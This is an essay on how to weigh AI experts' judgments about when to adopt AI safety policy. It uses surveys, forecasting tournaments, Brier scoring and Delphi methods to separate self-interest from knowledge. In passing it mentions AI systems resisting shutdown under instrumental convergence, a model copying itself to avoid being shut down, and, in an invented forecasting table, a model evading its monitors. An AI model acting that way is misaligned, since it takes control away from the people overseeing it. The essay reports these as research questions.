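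Researchers in the UCL survey who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). Some researchers who expect powerful AI want to hurry and others are alarmed, so we can't infer from a researcher's forecast how fast they want AI to be developed.

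### Survey authors have views too

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey came from "an organisation with a focus on existential risk". They say the survey's framing undermined its findings by treating researchers as having special access to the future and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also recommend scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

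The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to them as well. They say they began with an interest in democratizing AI research, and they call their 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Grace has argued publicly that under-regulation is far more dangerous than over-regulation. Both headline results fit what the researchers already thought.

Grace defends the survey's method by pointing out that her team varied the questions at random and that everyone who finished the survey was asked about extremely bad outcomes in two different ways. AI Impacts also notes that its response rate was much higher than the UCL survey's. Grace accepts that answers depend on framing, that "extremely bad outcomes" is ambiguous and that some non-response bias may remain.

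This answers the objection that a single loaded question produced the 5%. It doesn't answer the objection that any probability question leaves things out, which is a disagreement about what a survey of experts is for. An author's opinions can affect a result through the choice of questions, the people invited, the coding of answers and the headline. Readers can check most of these. Grace's survey is better designed for testing the effects of wording because it used random assignment, while the UCL survey is better for learning what researchers think about without prompting.

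Non-response is harder to check. One reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply. If 45% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 29%, which is much lower but still a sizeable minority.

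A low response rate doesn't necessarily make a survey unreliable. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 91% of the panel members contacted took part, but the overall response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped out. Pollsters can partly correct for the missing people because they know the age and income breakdown of the American population, but no equivalent breakdown exists for AI researchers.

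### Company staff and academics

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers by employer and found small differences. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Both findings fit the idea that people judge their own industry leniently. But company researchers were also more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), concerns that reflect badly on their employers.

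The most telling comparison is about training data, where AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Among academics, 47% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of industry researchers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, many of the industry researchers work for companies that don't build frontier models, and employees may care less about copyright costs than owners do.

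In interviews, researchers at AI companies and academics were more divided over the future of AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. They discussed AI that can do AI research and might therefore speed up its own improvement. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

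This counts against a simple theory of self-interest. If company staff played down whatever might bring regulation, they should have been the ones to call self-improving AI far-fetched. But some sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems will do. Self-interest could therefore explain either answer, so the answer staff gave is little evidence that self-interest influenced them.

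Participants offered other reasons for the difference. A former company researcher said insiders had watched earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which is a selection effect. Academics described pressure in the other direction. One said that raising the idea of runaway self-improvement could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that talking about it at a university could cost funding. Money and reputation may therefore be lowering the academics' estimates as well as raising those of company researchers.

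The participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One former company researcher said that setting a red line too early could block useful work, while setting it too late would make it useless when people needed it. Almost everyone favoured some form of transparency, including people who rejected red lines. Agreement between people with opposing stakes is more informative than agreement among people with the same stakes, because a single motive is unlikely to explain it.

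The four former company researchers had worked inside a company but no longer drew a salary there, and their views on the path to self-improving AI were mixed. If inside knowledge alone explained the confidence at the companies, these researchers should have been confident too. But they may have kept company shares, and people who doubt a company's mission have more reason to leave.

The sample is too small to show whether experts in different positions hold different views. If six of seven company researchers and four of nine academics held a view, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, and the team recruited ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, including connections made in an AI safety training programme. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped classify the participants' positions.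 A much larger group of 1,171 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to pace AI development, but the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

### Familiarity with the safety arguments

Experts can differ in what they have read as well as in where they work. In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The second group took existential risk much more seriously.

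Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

In Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with AI safety terms also tended to be more concerned about AI risk, but the survey can't show which came first. Some sceptics may not have heard the arguments, as safety researchers could infer from this result. However, people who are already worried also read more about AI risk and so learn its vocabulary, while a person who finds the subject silly will stop after one article. Knowing a term may also be a sign of membership in the safety community more than of knowledge, since an engineer can understand why a machine might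 resist being switched off without knowing the name for it.

Vael Gates came closer to testing this by putting the safety arguments to 97 AI researchers in interviews. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates, reports that 51% of the participants said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An hour of conversation doesn't change anyone's salary or shares, so this suggests that some disagreement comes from not having heard the arguments. The evidence is weak because the participants judged the effect themselves, there was no comparison group that talked about something else, and a persuasive interviewer can change minds even with a bad argument.

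### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares the company's employees with the American public. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this pattern, because the evidence constrains beliefs about 2030 much less than beliefs about today. Anthropic's staff have money and careers that depend on AI becoming very powerful, so they have a motive to believe a hopeful forecast.

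Inside knowledge would produce the same pattern. Someone who has used an unreleased model and watched several generations improve has reason to expect more from the next one, even if they agree with the public about current products. Selection would produce it too, because people who thought AI had stalled would be unlikely to apply for jobs at AI companies. The public may also have known much less about what a Nobel-level discovery involves.

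Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by surveying its own staff. Some employees have probably used unreleased models, while others, perhaps in the legal or finance departments, have similar shares in the company but little access to those models. If only the first group expected a great discovery by 2030, knowledge would be the better explanation. If both groups did, stakes, selection and the company's culture would look more important.

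The result wouldn't show when the employees want rules to begin. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could favour early audits because the technology is powerful, or oppose pacing because it would delay the discovery.

### What each design can separate

None of these studies can say how much of an expert's judgment comes from motive. They differ in which rival explanations they can remove.

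| Study | Can it separate motive from knowledge? | Can it separate motive from selection? | Can it measure the effect of wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | No | No | Yes, because random groups answered different versions |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | No, it compares employers only | No | Partly, because the same people saw a list and an open question |
| Field's survey of 111 experts | No, though it measures familiarity with safety ideas | No | No |
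| Gates's interviews | Partly, because people heard new arguments while their stakes stayed the same | Partly, because it went back to the same people | No |
| Field and colleagues, 25 interviews | Only a hint, from four former company staff | No, though participants described selection | No |
| Anthropic's staff and public surveys | No | No | No |

A better design would follow the same researchers as they change jobs. It would have to begin before they apply, because someone hoping for an offer already has a stake in the company. Every year, the researchers would be asked what date they think a precisely described audit rule should start.

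Suppose that university researchers are asked when an AI safety policy should be adopted. Those who later join a frontier company give an average date of January 2028, and those who stay give July 2027. This half-year gap is a selection effect, because no one has changed jobs yet. Two years later, those who stayed say January 2028 and those who moved say July 2029. Both groups have seen the same public news, which made the university group's date half a year later. The movers' date is now a year and a half later, so the new job accounts for about one year of that change, unless their views were already changing before they moved.

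That one-year difference could still come from owning shares, the influence of colleagues, or inside knowledge. Surveying people who leave the company helps to tell these explanations apart. A researcher who sells her shares and returns to a university still remembers what she saw. If the date she gives moves back by a year, the shares or the colleagues were probably responsible. If it doesn't change, inside knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. She should be surveyed soon after she leaves, because what she remembers about unreleased models will go out of date.

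Such a study could usually detect a one-year effect with about 70 researchers who moved to a frontier company and a much larger group who stayed at universities, if individual changes in the preferred date had a standard deviation of three years. If 5% of university researchers moved within two years, the panel would need about 1,400 people, roughly half as many as answered the 2023 survey.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this on AI researchers. AI Impacts has repeated its questions over several years, but it recruits people who have recently published, so answers may differ between surveys because different people responded. A cheaper version could ask the same employees for their dates before and after a sharp change in their company's share price. Their financial stake would change within days, and if the price moved for a reason such as interest rates, they would have learned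 almost nothing new about AI.

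## Testing judgments against forecasts that can be scored

Most timing judgments contain forecasts, some of which will eventually prove right or wrong. The fourth step is to separate those forecasts from the rest of the judgment and check them.

Suppose the engineer says, "Audits can wait until 2030, because companies will report fewer than five critical incidents to California in 2027, and an audit would cost each of them $50 million a year." Anyone will be able to check the first forecast against the state's published summaries, and the Illinois audits will show whether the cost was about right. No event can show whether audits can wait, because that also depends on how much harm she would accept to save the money. Checking the forecasts is still useful, because if a wish is distorting her judgment, it will probably distort them too.

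### Whether people predict AI just in time to save themselves

A popular claim about wishful forecasting is that people expect life-saving technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the claim to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date reportedly fell around the year the predictor would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

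Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used predictions made since 1950 and could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 50 years around that point, 20% would have fallen in the same window. AI Impacts also checked whether older people predicted shorter waits and found almost no correlation (−0.017).

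So fear of death doesn't seem to determine when people expect human-level AI. It might still influence predictions about mind copying, which would be a more direct way to escape death. Neither test measured the influence of money or status.

Just over a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Researchers may choose such a date because it makes their work seem important but is too distant for anyone to prove them wrong before they retire. People may also say twenty years when they have no idea how long AI will take.

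Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts showed the same pattern, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the pair had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so some people appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The people whose careers depended most on AGI were the most likely to give a date in that range, but this could easily be a selection effect, and the groups were small.

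### The 2022 persuasion tournament

A forecasting tournament gives better evidence than a collection of old predictions, because everyone answers the same questions and the organizers decide in advance what will count as a right answer. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters, who had strong forecasting records, and 89 experts. Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which was meant to discourage participants from misleading each other.

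The two groups continued to disagree widely about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. They disagreed less about what AI would do in the next few years. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

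AI reached that standard in July 2025. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
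| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the outcomes, superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The experts' smaller errors here therefore give little reason to put more trust in their higher estimates of the danger.

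Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts also overestimated how cheap clean hydrogen would become by more than superforecasters did. Experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

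The AI results also show why self-interest is hard to identify from forecasting errors. Superforecasters had no obvious financial stake in slow AI progress, yet their errors were all underestimates of progress. If an engineer with company shares had made the same errors, many people would have attributed them to financial interest.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the team recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, whom the team found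 partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

Participants read background material, argued on a forum and summarized each other's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. These are the two groups' median answers to that and some related questions:

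| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
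| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. They said that OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than the three had expected.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They and the organizers suggested about 250, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from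 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A legislator who hopes that a few years of evidence will bring the two sides together should therefore place little value on waiting.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that big changes usually come slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

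Motive may also have played a part. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, as one would expect if people were protecting their standing. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but say they haven't yet separated the two explanations.

One reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that AI safety researchers had more at stake than superforecasters. In this reader's view, the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters could raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% or 3% and lose little. This probably underestimates what superforecasters have to lose, because their reputation rests on a cautious method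 that a large revision would call into question. The only concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them, against their supposed interest, although the news at the time gave them a reason to.

The study couldn't settle the question, because the organizers chose people for their opinions and nobody's stake changed during the eight weeks. The small change in participants' views also isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

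People who disagree this much about the danger may still agree about policy. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the earlier model of waiting a year, if the harm is 10,000 times the policy's yearly cost, acting now is right when the yearly danger is above about 0.04%. Spread evenly to 2100, the concerned group's 20% is about 0.26% a year and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016%, so the concerned group should act and the sceptics should wait. If the harm is a million times the cost, both should act.

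### Extracting the reasoning from interviews

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, mapped the same dispute without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract conclusions and their supporting premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Its guests include many AI researchers and company leaders. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory.

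The opposing sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun is an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy is a safety researcher. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

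This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test experts' judgments, because events can show whether a forecast was right but can't settle a disagreement about values. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because motivated reasoning would also lead people to agree about the present and disagree about the future. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

The method involves some guesswork, because the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

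### Who changed their dates in 2026

To test whether a stake affects how people respond to news, one could ask people with different stakes the same question before and after the same event. The closest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. That happened in November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders.

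In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, but on this question they no longer did.

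The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, three of the group's researchers moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates had moved only slightly by August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described new ways of forecasting the automation of coding.

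METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of this by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

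Others also shortened their timelines. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, everyone who revised their AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Revisions like these are easier to compare as odds. The Redwood revision multiplied the odds by about 2.3. If an engineer who started at 10% and a campaigner who started at 60% had both given the same news that much weight, they would now be at about 20% and 78%. An engineer who moved only to 12% would have given the news much less weight, and it would be fair to ask why.

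No published comparison tests judgments against scorable forecasts for people with clearly different stakes. The forecast revisions of 2026 come mostly from people who study AI risk or forecasting, and they answered different questions. They all moved in the same direction, which suggests they were responding to events but doesn't show whether company staff or committed sceptics moved as much.

Revisions are most informative when they go against a person's public position. In 2025, *AI 2027* moved its forecast to later dates, which weakened its own headline and would have been awkward for anyone mainly interested in attention. Its November revision returned to the year in the title, so that change is weaker evidence of honesty, though the METR estimate was a good reason for it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to having made forecasts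 in March 2025 that were too slow. But the admission makes Todd's argument at the time, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, look stronger.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, four had missed, all by predicting too much too soon. Three of those four came from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, which probably explains much of the difference. Self-interest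 could make the leaders' predicted dates either too early or too late, as it could with company researchers' forecasts of self-improving AI.

Forecasters can also have a stake in AI progress. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to outperform them. The objection may be right, but the company's business depends on when that happens.

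On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats the summer 2026 gap as a statistical tie. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An adviser could therefore ask a good bot for a second forecast. A bot owns no shares that could bias its forecast, although the company that trained it may care how it answers questions about AI.

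### Scoring an invented expert

The Brier score grades a forecast by the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

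Suppose that in January 2027 the engineer gives probabilities for five events. Each of them would strengthen the case for early rules, which could reduce the value of her shares. A year later, her invented record looks like this:

| Event during 2027 | Her forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company reports a critical incident to California | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.4 |
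| A model evades its monitors in ordinary use | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | −0.7 |
| A thief copies a frontier model | 10% | Yes | 0.81 | −0.9 |
| A company withdraws a model for safety reasons | 20% | No | 0.04 | +0.2 |
| An AI agent's cyberattack costs over $1 billion | 10% | No | 0.01 | +0.1 |
| Average | 26% | 3 of 5 | 0.30 | −0.34 |

Her average Brier score of 0.30 is worse than she would have got by saying 50% every time. The last column shows the direction of her errors, which the Brier score hides because squaring removes the sign. The column's average matters more than any single entry, since the difference is always negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't. Her probabilities add up to 1.3 expected events and three happened, so she underestimated the danger by an average of 34 percentage points, in the direction that suits her as a shareholder.

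This is still weak evidence of bias. Even if all five of her probabilities had been exactly right and the events were independent, at least three would have happened about 9% of the time, so about one in 11 unbiased experts would have a record this bad. The events are probably correlated, because a year of fast AI progress would make most of them more likely, and that makes several errors in the same direction more common. Reliably detecting an average bias of 10 percentage points would take more than 100 independent questions.

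The engineer's score is more informative when compared with other forecasts. She could also forecast events that don't affect her shares, such as the price of computer memory or the result of an election. If she underestimates only the dangers, her stake becomes a more likely explanation. People without shares could answer the same five questions. If they missed the same three events, the year was probably just surprising.

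The AI Futures Project has published a real record of this kind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, for example, and the best model got 74.5%. One would expect them to overestimate progress like this if a stake in the danger had influenced them. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted, and in November 2026 AI's effect on research turned out much larger than their models had suggested. They also initially reported 65% when averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, because they thought that average was a worse measure. Overall, their errors don't lean consistently in either direction,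 though they were grading themselves.

### Why a good score isn't enough

In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would be a dangerous guide to safety policy, because someone who predicted no catastrophe every year would have a perfect score until one happened.

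Scores are also bad at detecting the small errors that can reverse a timing judgment. In the model's first example, acting now was right if the yearly danger was 5% and wrong if it was 3%. If the yearly danger is really 5%, a person who says 3% can expect a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 5%. It would take several hundred similar questions to tell them apart, and we can't observe several hundred years of AI risk before deciding when to act.

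Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some questions, but were much less accurate than over short periods. A person deciding in 2026 whether audits can wait until 2030 needs a four-year forecast about a subject that has surprised nearly everyone since 2022.

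Some parts of a judgment about when to adopt a policy will never be scored. A forecaster who predicted the olympiad medal may not know how long it takes to train an auditor, or how much delay in new medicines is worth accepting for a safer launch. Even after 2027, nobody will be able to look up how much harm an audit law would have prevented in Illinois that year, because the audits won't have started.

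## Asking experts in ways that reduce the effect of their position

A forecasting record takes years to build, but a committee that can still question its experts can change how it asks. This is the fifth step in weighing a timing judgment. Suppose a state legislature has invited nine experts, some with shares in AI companies and some from safety nonprofits, to advise on when yearly audits of frontier AI companies should start. Its staff could proceed in this order:

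1. Ask each expert in writing for chances, costs and lead times, and only then for a date.
2. Collect the answers privately, show everyone the results without names, and let the experts revise.
3. Score the forecasts that events will soon settle.
4. Ask questions that test whether an expert's date depends on who gains from it.
5. Have the experts write down now what would later change their date.
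6. Announce each expert's stakes, and decide who may advise and who may vote.

Privacy and scoring mainly discourage strategic statements. Questions about who gains, and commitments made in advance, can also expose motivated reasoning.

### Parts before the verdict

An expert who has already announced a date for adopting a policy can easily choose estimates of the chances and costs to fit it. Asking for the estimates first makes this harder. Some of the best evidence comes from hiring research by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, who reported in 2005 that people judging applicants for police chief treated a strength, such as street experience or education, as more important when a man had it. People who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex did not favour men.

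For audits, the form could ask for the inputs to the earlier model of waiting a year. Suppose the engineer gives the figures from that model's first example, in which acting now is better by 0.5, and then writes "not yet". The chair can ask what the figures leave out. The engineer might reply that a weak audit would give the public false confidence, and other people can examine that reason. If she instead lowers the yearly chance of danger from 5% to 3%, the chair can ask what she has learned since she filled in the form.

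An expert who estimates every input can work backwards from the date she wants, since small changes to several inputs are enough to reverse the result. Staff can make that harder by asking different people for different parts. For example, they can ask auditors how long it takes to train an auditor, and security testers what current models can do. If neither group sees the total, neither can adjust its figures to get the total it wants. The staff must then combine the parts themselves, which gives whoever designs the formula some power over the answer, so they should publish the formula before the figures arrive.

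### Private answers before discussion

In an open hearing, the first confident speaker influences everyone who follows, and an employee knows that her manager may be watching. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for the US military in the 1950s, avoids both problems by having experts answer privately. A coordinator then sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons behind them, without names, and the experts answer again. This continues for a few rounds.

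In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end.

There is some evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy, although a range of answers can narrow without becoming more correct. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found Delphi groups more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

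Delphi fails when most of the panel is biased in the same direction. If seven of the nine experts own shares and say 2030, while the other two say 2027, the median is 2030 however many rounds they complete. The two dissenters may also drift towards 2030 because it is the majority view. The staff should publish the first-round answers as well as the last, and give separate medians for people with different stakes. They should also ask anyone who changed their answer to name the argument that persuaded them.

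Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small field, where people recognize one another's favourite arguments. And privacy doesn't correct a sincere bias, as the company-valuation experiment showed.

### Rewards for accuracy

Scoring forecasts gives experts a reason to say what they believe. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will report a critical incident next year. If she gives 30% as her forecast, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she gives 60%, it is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30, which is worse.

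In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected loss of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero only when she reports her true belief, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Now add an outside reward of *b* for each unit of reported probability, so that reporting 100% instead of 0% earns her *b*. A safety researcher whose grants grow with alarm might be in this position. The best report becomes *p* + *b*/2, up to a maximum of 100%. If *b* is 0.4, someone who believes 30% does best by reporting 50%:

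| Report | Expected Brier loss | Outside reward | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Small exaggerations cost very little under the Brier score, so even a modest outside reward makes some exaggeration worthwhile.

The engineer has the opposite incentive, since alarming forecasts could harm her career. Suppose that reporting 100% instead of 0% would cost her an expected $2,000 in promotion prospects, and that the legislature deducts $1,000 times her Brier score from her fee. Then *b* is −2, and her best report is 0% whatever she believes. To limit the distortion to five percentage points, the legislature would have to multiply her score by $20,000. For a founder with $10 million at stake, the multiplier would have to be $100 million, so a legislature cannot offset large outside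 stakes this way.

Scoring also doesn't correct a belief that wishful thinking has already distorted, as the lawsuit experiment showed. A prize for the single best forecaster can even make forecasts worse, because it rewards extreme guesses that occasionally turn out right.

Rewarding accuracy is harder on long-range questions, because many experts will have retired before anyone can pay them. The delay also weakens the incentive, since at 5% interest, $1,000 payable in 2050 is worth about $310 today. Nobody could collect for correctly predicting human extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues have proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. Organizers can score these predictions within weeks, but if both groups share a mistake, the method rewards people for repeating it. It is safer to score only short-range forecasts,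 such as forecasts of next year's incident reports, and treat long-range ones as opinions.

### Questions that change the result or the winner

Telling people to be fair has little effect, but asking them to imagine the opposite result can help. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. They told some participants to be as objective as possible, but these people still rated the study they agreed with more highly and ended up more convinced of their original view. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this group showed no such bias.

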